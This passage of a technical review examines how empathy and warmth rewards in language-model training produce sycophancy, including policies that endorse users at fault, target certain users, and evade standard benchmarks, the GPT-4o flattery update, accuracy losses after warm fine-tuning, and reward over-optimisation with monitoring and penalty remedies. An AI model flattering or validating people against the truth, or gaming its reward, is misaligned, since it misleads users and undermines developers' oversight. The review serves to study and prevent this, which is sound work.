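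Stating users' goals protected most of them, but those who wanted agreement now got endorsement almost regardless of what they had done, which hardly helps someone at fault. Zhang and colleagues treat these runs as a way to understand the mechanism, not as a remedy, since most real users don't announce such a goal. They also tried marking each type of user with an arbitrary tag, but their single run produced no targeting. Williams and colleagues got targeting from favourite colours, but they used a different model and training method, and the model in Zhang and colleagues' tagged run had settled on an unusual way of earning reward. It is therefore still unclear how meaningful a cue must be to produce targeting.

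### Tests that missed the change

The trained policies looked normal on three standard benchmarks, although endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points:

- **A measure of validation** on the same Reddit replies rose by less than 2 points and in some runs fell by up to 8. It counted most warm replies as validating even when they named the poster's fault, so it measured warmth.
- **SycophancyEval**, which mainly tests whether a model gives up correct factual answers to agree with a user, stayed within about 4 points of the starting model for the Qwen policies. (Whether training for warmth causes factual errors is a separate dispute.)
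- **EQ-Bench3**, the test of emotional intelligence on which *PERM* reported its gains, gave all the Qwen policies scores between 48 and 58, with no relation to the share of agreement-seekers.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER with difficult users and found improvement on most measures. Its benchmark has six kinds of adversarial conversation, in which simulated users gaslight the agent, escalate or press it for unconditional validation. The scoring penalises formulaic replies. The study compared two RLVER models with two untrained ones, each with and without written reasoning, across 480 conversations. The RLVER model trained by PPO with reasoning had a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected the users' hidden intentions 47 per cent more often.

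Training improved the users' reactions but did not significantly improve the model's score on a separate measure of how well it tracks the user's emotional state. S K and colleagues limit this finding to RLVER's family of simulators and don't treat it as evidence about the model's understanding or its fitness for clinical use.

The audit is good evidence that an RLVER policy can keep hostile simulated users engaged, but it didn't measure endorsement of people at fault. A user who demands unconditional validation is presumably pleased to get it, so a high final score could come from handling the demand well or from giving in to it. A developer could tell which only by using a test where it is known who is at fault.

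### Released models

Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other researchers had trained for empathy, comparing each with the model it started from. Before the test, they recorded a prediction that two of these models, RLVER-GRPO and MINT-4B, would more often endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. RLVER-GRPO did, by 3.1 points according to Qwen3.6 and 5.6 according to Gemma-4. MINT-4B's rate fell by 0.4 points according to Qwen3.6 and rose by only 2.6 according to Gemma-4, so the prediction that both would show the effect failed.

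MINT-1.7B, two PPO versions of RLVER and Kardia-R1 also showed the effect under both judges, which makes five of the six models with usable results. Kardia-R1's endorsement of these posters rose from 30 to 64 per cent. A seventh model cut off too many of its replies to be usable. None of the models endorsed only the people who asked for reassurance.

This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs, because each model differs from its starting point in training data, reward and algorithm. It still suggests that the problem isn't confined to the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained. A large increase like Kardia-R1's is worth investigating whatever caused it.

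### Penalties for endorsement

Zhang and colleagues first tried to reduce undeserved endorsement by penalizing the policy for endorsing users who wanted reflection or analysis, while still hiding users' goals from it. Endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. In the third, it fell in conversations like the training ones but rose by 9.5 points for Reddit posters who were at fault and asked for honesty.

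They then tried a penalty that depended on whether the user was at fault. The first version collapsed. A second version, designed so that the policy couldn't avoid the penalty by rewording the reply, removed endorsement in one run, partly removed it in another and didn't remove any in the third. It preserved about 7 points more deserved endorsement than a penalty on all endorsement did. But this kind of penalty requires judging the user's conduct, and a developer who trains on real conversations usually has only the user's account of it.

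Zhang and colleagues don't recommend any of these penalties. Shapira and colleagues derived a different one, which subtracts just enough from the reward of agreeing replies to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. In their theory, this keeps the policy as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that exact penalty, so the failures they reported aren't direct evidence against it, but they are a reason to repeat any such test over several runs.

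The study has other limits. It covers one kind of training and two model families, and each test was a single reply to an English post, although the training conversations were in Chinese. Qwen3.6 both played the users and served as one of the judges, so it matters that Gemma-4 and the human labellers agreed with it. The most important limit is that the users in training were simulated, and the real people who wrote the test posts never received the replies.

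### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, added a reward based on ratings from real users rather than on a sentiment classifier. OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

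OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

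This account fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. But it isn't a controlled test, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI gives only an early assessment, without figures. The two posts therefore don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

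The posts also don't establish whether the model agreed more with everyone or targeted particular users. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. A model could use stored memories to identify which users to target, so it would be worth comparing replies to the same message with different stored details.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for reasons similar to those seen in the simulated experiments. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward,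 so they were likely to favour a model that had learned to please raters. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when such trials go well.

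## Whether training for warmth lowers accuracy

Warm agents may misjudge a quarrel by telling a user who is at fault that he did nothing wrong. They may also get plain facts wrong, for instance by agreeing with a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026) that models trained to sound warmer make more mistakes of this kind. In October 2026 Shi and colleagues replied that most of the increase comes from the training data rather than the warmth. Neither side used an empathy reward in its main experiments, so the dispute bears on such rewards only indirectly.

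### Training on warmer answers

Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else has written. For a message x and a given answer y, training lowers

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the answer's t-th token. There is no scorer and no reward. The model can learn to be as warm as its examples, but nothing pushes it further, whereas a policy trained against a classifier keeps gaining as long as its score rises.

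Ibrahim and colleagues drew 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, spread evenly over factual, technical, creative and other requests. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 answers to be warmer, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, and the researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth with the GPT-2 score that does badly at ranking pairs of replies, but human raters also found the trained models warmer.

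The models answered questions in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the test. The last column gives the average rise in error rate after warm training.

| Test | Content | Questions | Rise in errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 500 | 8.4 |
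| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

In a regression that controls for model and test, warm training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 points. The coefficient of 0.4266 means that warm training multiplied the odds of an error by e^0.4266, or about 1.5. The abstract mentions rises of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

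An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes some of the models' answers. The warm Mistral-Small named John Swinney when asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It also apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user they were absolutely right. The printed question contains no earlier mix-up, and the correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

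### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In other versions the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and warm models made more errors than on plain questions, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Since the gap was already about 7 points on plain questions, only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater readiness to agree with the user. When the user also made an emotional statement, the gap was 12.1 points.

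### The original study's controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks:

- **General ability.** The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Refusals of harmful requests also stayed at similar rates.
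- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length lowered the effect of warm training only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Cold training.** Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o also trained on cold versions of the same conversations. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of them.
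- **Prompting.** The same three models, untrained but instructed to be warm, showed a similar loss that was smaller and less consistent.

The cold models are the most important check. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact lost in the first rewriting was therefore probably missing from both sets, which makes lost facts an unlikely explanation for the difference between the warm and cold models.

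The cold answers were not neutral, though, because the instructions for them also asked for concise, direct text, which might improve accuracy by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold sets may differ in more than warmth. GPT-4o also needed a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm, so its two versions are less comparable than those of the open models. Llama-8B and Mistral-Small had no cold versions.

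### Fine-tuning on the same conversations without warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that the missing comparison is a model trained on the original answers, with their tone unchanged. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's answers, the second made every answer warm, and the third, called "adaptive", matched the tone to the request: direct for facts and code, firm for corrections, professional for medicine and law, and warm for personal troubles.

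They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points, first for the original answers and then for the warm ones. MASK measures belief honesty by pressuring a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true, for example by asking for an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
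|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Belief honesty | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the unaltered answers lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones, and sometimes more. Warmth added a noticeable loss only in factual recall, where Llama and Qwen dropped a further 4 points, while DeepSeek differed by 9 points in the other direction. With 500 questions, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

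Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift: long chats with ChatGPT differ too much from short questions with one right answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives evidence that neutral fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions, its accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. Methods that limited how far the model's outputs could drift cut the loss to 1.7 points or less.

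### Whether the reply answers the cold control

The cold models in the *Nature* study trained on these same conversations and mostly did not lose accuracy, which suggests that the conversations did not cause the warm models' losses. Shi and colleagues trained no cold models and no models larger than 8 billion parameters, so they cannot directly rebut this result.

Both findings could be correct, because the experiments differed in several ways. Shi and colleagues trained on 15,870 conversations once, while Ibrahim and colleagues went through 1,617 conversations twice. Shi and colleagues therefore trained on about five times as much text, and their learning rate was twice as high. Heavier training of smaller models could damage their general abilities in a way that hides any effect of tone. In the *Nature* study, the only model that lost general knowledge was also the smallest.

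Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that appears in both studies. It is also one of the two without a cold version, so its errors in the *Nature* study may have come from fine-tuning in general rather than from training for warmth.

The unaltered answers are an imperfect control too. They came from a version of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier, while GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold answers. Training on the older text may have taught the control models to imitate a weaker model, which would make the warm models look better by comparison.

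The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and required an exact match with the stored answer for TriviaQA. Warm models in the *Nature* study kept their multiple-choice scores on MMLU while making more mistakes in free text, so a multiple-choice test may miss the loss in dispute. Exact matching can exaggerate a loss by penalising correct answers that are worded differently. Multiple choice can also exaggerate it, because warm training makes models worse at keeping to the answer format, and Cheung and Yang (2026) avoided it for that reason in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*.

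Shi and colleagues have shown that a drop in accuracy after warm fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that warmth was the cause. Their stronger claim, that warmth is not the root cause, fits most of their results but doesn't explain those for the larger models. The obvious next experiment is to train the five original models on ChatGPT's unaltered answers, with the original settings and free-text questions.

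### Matched tasks and adaptive tone

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples on the kinds of task they later tested, such as mathematics, medicine, safety and counselling. GPT-4o answered each one twice, once warmly and once in the tone assigned to its source. Training on the warm answers lowered Llama's mathematics score by 1 point, compared with 14 points for unaltered ShareGPT answers, and did not lower its scores in factual recall or on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek's scores did not fall in mathematics or factual recall.

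This is consistent with distribution shift, but there are two other possible explanations. The training set was less than a third as large, so the models had less opportunity to forget. It also included practice problems from GSM8K and MedQA, though the models also maintained their accuracy on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which were not in the training set.

Belief honesty is the main exception. After warm training on the matched tasks, it fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The adaptive versions, trained on the same questions, scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the warm ones, and they also scored higher in all three comparisons on the ShareGPT data. The test has only 125 items, so each gap is uncertain, but all six are in the same direction. Uniform warmth therefore seems to make models less likely to stand by their beliefs, at least compared with a mixture that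 includes firm corrections.

On the ShareGPT data, training for an adaptive tone lowered all three models' scores for empathy in counselling, while warm training raised them. Adaptive training also did little to reduce sycophancy. On a test where a user states an opinion and the model then chooses an answer, Llama avoided the user's answer 4 per cent of the time before training and 10 per cent after adaptive training on the matched tasks.

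Cheung and Yang found another case where the design of the data mattered more than warmth itself. Using the same ShareGPT source, ordinary warm rewriting made two of four models easier to talk into harmful answers. They then made the users in the training conversations more disagreeable and had the assistant reply in a warm, calming way. Models trained on these conversations became warmer and refused more harmful requests than the original models, though their MMLU scores fell modestly. The refusal printed as an example lacks candour, however, because the trained model answers a request for torture methods by saying it isn't sure what the user means.

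### Warmth by instruction alone

A system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't cause forgetting. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a series of increasingly warm prompts, and its mathematics score still fell at every step, from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent. Factual recall dropped from 73 to 62 per cent under the warmest style, taken from Ibrahim and colleagues, though exact-match scoring may account for part of the drop. With a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics, the model scored 90 per cent in mathematics and 75 per cent in factual recall.

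With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same warm style raised the mathematics score from 39 to 65 per cent, possibly because the detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning, but lowered the medical reasoning score from 43 to 22 per cent. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without any retraining, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

Prompting current models for accuracy reveals a related tension. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations where a good reply may need to validate the user or to disagree. A prompt to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them also failed more often to give validation that the user deserved. In a smaller test, two of four models still failed more often in this way when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

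A user's emotions can also affect models without warmth training. Shi and colleagues' EMOFACT benchmark adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after an ordinary question. The Llama model without warmth training fell from 43 to 29 per cent on medical reasoning, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering. The warm version trained on matched tasks lost only 4 points, perhaps because it had practised medical questions. Belief honesty rose with emotional wording in every model tested, so the greater harm Ibrahim and colleagues found with sad users does not extend to every kind of error.

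### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The most direct test of how an empathy reward affects factual accuracy is a single reinforcement-learning run by Shi and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 emotional messages and tested it after 500 steps. The reward, PERM, combines three empathy scores with a penalty for poor general quality. A small language model, GLM-4-9B, gave the scores.

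The model's score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score for factual recall fell from 0.35 to 0.29, and its score for belief honesty fell from 0.26 to 0.20. Scores stayed at 0.87 for mathematics, 0.77 on TruthfulQA and 0.92 for safety, while medical knowledge scores rose by 0.02 and coding scores by 0.04. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 3.6 to 3.1 per cent.

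The two losses are small for tests of this size. The drop in honesty is seven or eight of 125 items, with a standard error of about 5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The drop in factual recall is about 30 of 500 questions, or roughly two standard errors. That would be suggestive in a single test, but it is one of the two largest falls among eleven tests, and one or two sizeable changes can appear by chance. Another run with a different random seed might not reproduce either loss.

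The run also lacks the kind of control that Shi and colleagues ask of Ibrahim and colleagues, which here would be the same model trained on the same messages with a reward that ignored empathy. The recall loss, if real, could therefore come from 500 steps of training on emotional messages rather than from the empathy scores.

Wang and colleagues measured how training the same Qwen model on RLVER's simulated emotion scores affected its other abilities. They used MATH500 to test mathematics, LiveCodeBench to test programming and IFEval to test instruction following.

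| Version | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

Mathematics scores fell slightly in all four versions, while programming scores rose. Instruction following improved a little without written reasoning and worsened a little with it. None of this suggests serious damage, and the run by Shi and colleagues also left mathematics scores intact. But these three tests don't measure factual recall or whether a model corrects a user's false belief. In the *Nature* study, the warm models gave more wrong answers to factual questions even though their mathematics scores held steady.

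SycophancyEval scores barely changed for Zhang and colleagues' Qwen policies, which adds a little evidence that such training need not make a model give in to users on facts. There is little direct evidence that rewards based on empathy or emotion harm factual accuracy. It comes mainly from one unrepeated run with two modest drops in accuracy, and the tests in other runs mostly measured something other than factual accuracy.

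The reward's design is still a reason for caution. If the scorer gives a true answer and a false one the same reward, the best policy keeps the starting model's odds between them, but the reward doesn't correct the policy if training on emotional messages makes it forget a fact. The scores may well differ when the truth disappoints the user. Suppose a model starts with an 80 per cent chance of telling a sad user that the Earth is round, and this correction earns 0.05 less than warmly agreeing that it is flat. With β at 0.1, that gap divides the odds of the true answer by e^0.5, so the best policy gives the true answer 71 per cent of the time. With β at 0.01, the value in Shi and colleagues' run, the figure falls below 3 per cent, though 500 steps of training would probably leave it well above that.

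The quality penalty in the PERM reward offers some protection against lost accuracy because it includes an accuracy score. But GLM-4-9B assigns that score without a reference answer, so the policy isn't penalized for a false statement that GLM-4-9B scores as accurate.

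## Monitoring a training run and correcting the reward

The reward rises in nearly every training run, including runs where the policy ends up telling wedding stories or agreeing with people who are at fault. A developer therefore needs measurements that are not part of the reward, and should decide before training which values of these measurements will end the run. Saving a copy of the policy at each measurement lets the developer return to an earlier version.

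### What to log

Every 50 or 100 steps, the policy answers a fixed set of messages that never appear in training. The developer then records:

- **The reward**, both overall and for each kind of message, such as grief, quarrels and office requests.
- **A second scorer** that never supplies the reward. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the first model. After about 150,000 samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the second.
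- **The KL divergence from the starting model**, both in total and per token, because longer replies raise the total even if the policy's word choices have changed no further. A very large value can indicate a bug.
- **Reply length.**
- **Repeated phrases**, for instance the share of replies that contain the most common four-word phrase.
- **Endorsement of people at fault**, measured on a few hundred quarrels with known verdicts, such as the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues used.
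- **A sample for people to read**, perhaps 50 replies. That is too few to measure a rate, since a true endorsement rate of 34 per cent would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. But readers can find faults that nobody thought to count, like a smile in every story.

Two scorers trained on halves of the same data learn the same raters' preferences. If those raters favored replies that took the user's side, both scorers will rate such replies highly. A better second scorer would be trained on ratings from different people who answered a different question, such as which reply is fairer to everyone in the quarrel. The developer should also use it sparingly, because choosing the best of twenty runs by its score is a form of best-of-n sampling against it.

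### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and then falls as a policy trains against an imperfect scorer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then trained policies with PPO against the learned models and used the original one to measure true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

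quality = d (a − b ln d)

Quality is 0 for the starting model. The constant a sets the early gains, and b sets how fast the scorer's errors reduce them. Quality peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero, which gives d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, where the KL is about 20.

| KL in nats | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
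| Quality | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0 |

In this example, stopping at half the best KL loses only 5 per cent of the possible gain, while continuing to four times the best KL loses 38 per cent. Stopping too early is usually the less harmful mistake. However, the best KL is very sensitive to b. It is 7 if b is 0.5 and 106 if b is 0.3, so a developer can't safely copy a KL limit from someone else's run.

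The curve is an empirical fit, and it fails near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. In these experiments b fell as the learned reward model grew, so better reward models allowed more training. Policy size made little difference, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. Best-of-n sampling followed a different formula, d(a − bd), and used much less KL for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

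The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and did not improve quality at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. But Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL.

Later work broadly confirms the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits results from methods like DPO when GPT-4 judges the replies, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a developer shouldn't assume that shorter replies mean a healthy run.

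Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. They conclude that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer and K is the KL limit. The reason is that the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and a limited number of comparisons can identify the best of only so many replies. If every comparison is relevant to every message, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data.

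In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, √ln M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak quality when the labels had no noise. For the smallest scorer, plain ln M fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies they had already sampled, and have not yet tested the rule by training a policy or with human preferences.

All three studies used a model's judgement as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out a further source of over-optimisation, labels that differ from what people want. If raters chose the endorsing reply to the man at the wedding, scores from a second scorer trained on their choices could keep rising as undeserved endorsement spread. The log therefore needs a separate measure of endorsement.

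### When to stop

This invented log is from a training run with an empathy scorer as the reward. The phrase column is the share of replies containing "that sounds really hard", and the last column is the share of at-fault posters whom the policy endorses.

| Step | Reward | Second scorer | KL | Words per reply | Phrase | Endorsed at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 | 62 | 4% | 34% |
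| 100 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 3 | 70 | 6% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 8 | 78 | 9% | 38% |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 15 | 91 | 17% | 44% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 24 | 108 | 31% | 52% |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 36 | 127 | 48% | 61% |

Suppose the developer decided beforehand to stop if the second scorer's score fell more than 0.02 below its best value, or if endorsement rose more than 5 points above its starting level. The run ends at step 300, when endorsement has risen 10 points, and the developer keeps the policy from step 200. Without the endorsement column, the run would have continued to step 500, and the developer would have kept the policy from step 300. That policy scores 0.01 higher on the second scorer than the step-200 policy, which is probably noise, and uses the stock phrase twice as often.

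The most useful replies to read after stopping are those with a high reward and a low second score. They show what the policy has learned to exploit and are good examples for retraining the scorer. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining by assuming that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. If k successive scorers each cover an equal part of the distance, final quality rises by b d ln k. In the example above, replacing the scorer once, halfway to a d of 4.5, would raise final quality from 1.79 to about 3.0. That estimate is untested, and new labels help only if the raters object to the fault in these replies.

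### Capped and combined rewards

Suppose the starting model gives the man at the wedding the endorsing reply 34 per cent of the time, the candid reply 30 per cent, the cheerful one 20 per cent and the curt one 16 per cent. The empathy scorer gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, as in the first example of a training step. The formula for the best policy, with β at 0.1, then gives these shares under different rewards:

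| Reward | Endorsing | Candid | Cheerful | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34% | 30% | 20% | 16% |
| Empathy score | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| Empathy score, capped at 0.8 | 52% | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| Lower of two empathy scores | 75% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Capped score, plus 0.2 if the reply is accurate | 13% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Empathy score, minus 0.175 for endorsing him | 34% | 64% | 2% | 0% |

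A cap on the score stops the policy from getting more reward by being warmer than necessary. The endorsing and candid replies get the same reward under the cap, so a GRPO group of three endorsing replies and one candid reply produces no update. The uncapped score penalized the candid reply heavily. Endorsement still rises from 34 to 52 per cent, because the endorsing and candid replies both replace the cheerful and curt ones. To set the cap, the developer can ask people which replies are warm enough and look up the scores of those replies. Different kinds of message may need different caps, since a request to shorten an email needs hardly any warmth.

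**Several scorers** protect against mistakes that only one of them makes. Lambert lists ensembles of reward models among the remedies for over-optimisation. In the table, taking the lower of the two scores removes the cheerful reply almost entirely, because the second scorer gives it only 0.3. But it does not reduce endorsement, because both scorers give the endorsing reply 0.9.

Extra reward terms can also interfere with each other. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. Rewarding accuracy and correct formatting together worked better than rewarding either alone, but using all five of their rewards at once lowered performance. The model also learned to pad its answers with emotion words, because synonyms weren't penalised and each extra word might match the correct label. Lian and colleagues therefore multiplied the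 reward by a factor that shrinks as the list gets longer. For a clip with two correct emotions and an answer that lists six, their three versions of the factor are 0.20, 0.33 and 0.39. All three stopped the padding and lowered the performance score only slightly, from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. The milder versions were better because the strictest caused the reward to deteriorate during training. Unlike an emotion recogniser, a comforting agent has no correct labels to count against, but a mild penalty is also worth trying first if it pads its replies.

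**An accuracy score** makes the reward depend on whether a reply is true. In the table, an accuracy bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the candid reply over the endorsing one by e^2, or about 7. For factual questions, the developer can mix in examples with stored answers, so that the bonus doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The bonus is less reliable for quarrels, because the scorer has only the user's account. The training data also needs to include messages from people who did nothing wrong. Otherwise the policy could earn the bonus by finding fault with everyone.

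### The reward gap and an agreement penalty

The last row of the table uses the correction that Shapira and colleagues derived. The correction starts from what they call the reward gap, the average reward of replies that agree with a user's false belief minus the average reward of replies that correct that belief.

The test for this gap used questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, each followed by a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each question, a model wrote 64 replies under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

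The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to another model, larger samples produced more agreement on questions where the gap favoured agreement and less on the others. A developer can run the same check on an empathy scorer before training, using quarrels in which the user was at fault. The two sets of replies should be equally warm and long. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging style.

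They trace the gap to the choices that labellers make between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. How strongly labellers prefer one reply counts as well as how often. Suppose the agreeing reply has a 60 per cent chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, and a 1 per cent chance in the tenth. Its average log odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

so a reward model that fits these choices gives agreement a slightly lower average reward, even though it wins most of the time. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can therefore offset a mild general taste for agreement. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the replies. If they are right, the man at the wedding is a poor choice of rater for replies to his own message.

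Their correction subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β ln (m_e / m_o), or 0 if that is negative

Here m_e is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's endorsing replies, and m_o is the same average over its non-endorsing replies. In the invented example m_e is 8,103 and m_o is 1,402, so λ is 0.1 × ln 5.78, or 0.175. Endorsement returns to exactly 34 per cent. The candid reply more than doubles its share while the cheerful and curt ones lose share, so the policy still learns from the scorer which non-endorsing replies are warmer.

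The correction only stops endorsement from rising. If the starting model tells a third of such men they did nothing wrong, the trained model will too, and a developer who wants a lower rate needs a larger penalty. Calculating λ for every message would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single value. That holds the average rate steady, but endorsement could still rise for some users if it fell for others.

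Shapira and colleagues have not trained a policy with this penalty. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they expect detectors to have trouble with replies that agree through selective framing. A policy could learn to agree in that way during training. This risk is serious because the penalties Zhang and colleagues tried on simulated conversations gave inconsistent results, and the filters Williams and colleagues tried let borderline conversations through. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, which is much easier for claims about muscle and fat than for claims about a family quarrel.

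### Penalizing replies that match the user's mood

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty on emotional mirroring. They argue that adult raters favour comforting replies, while adolescents also need practice at questioning anxious thoughts. Their reward is

R = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

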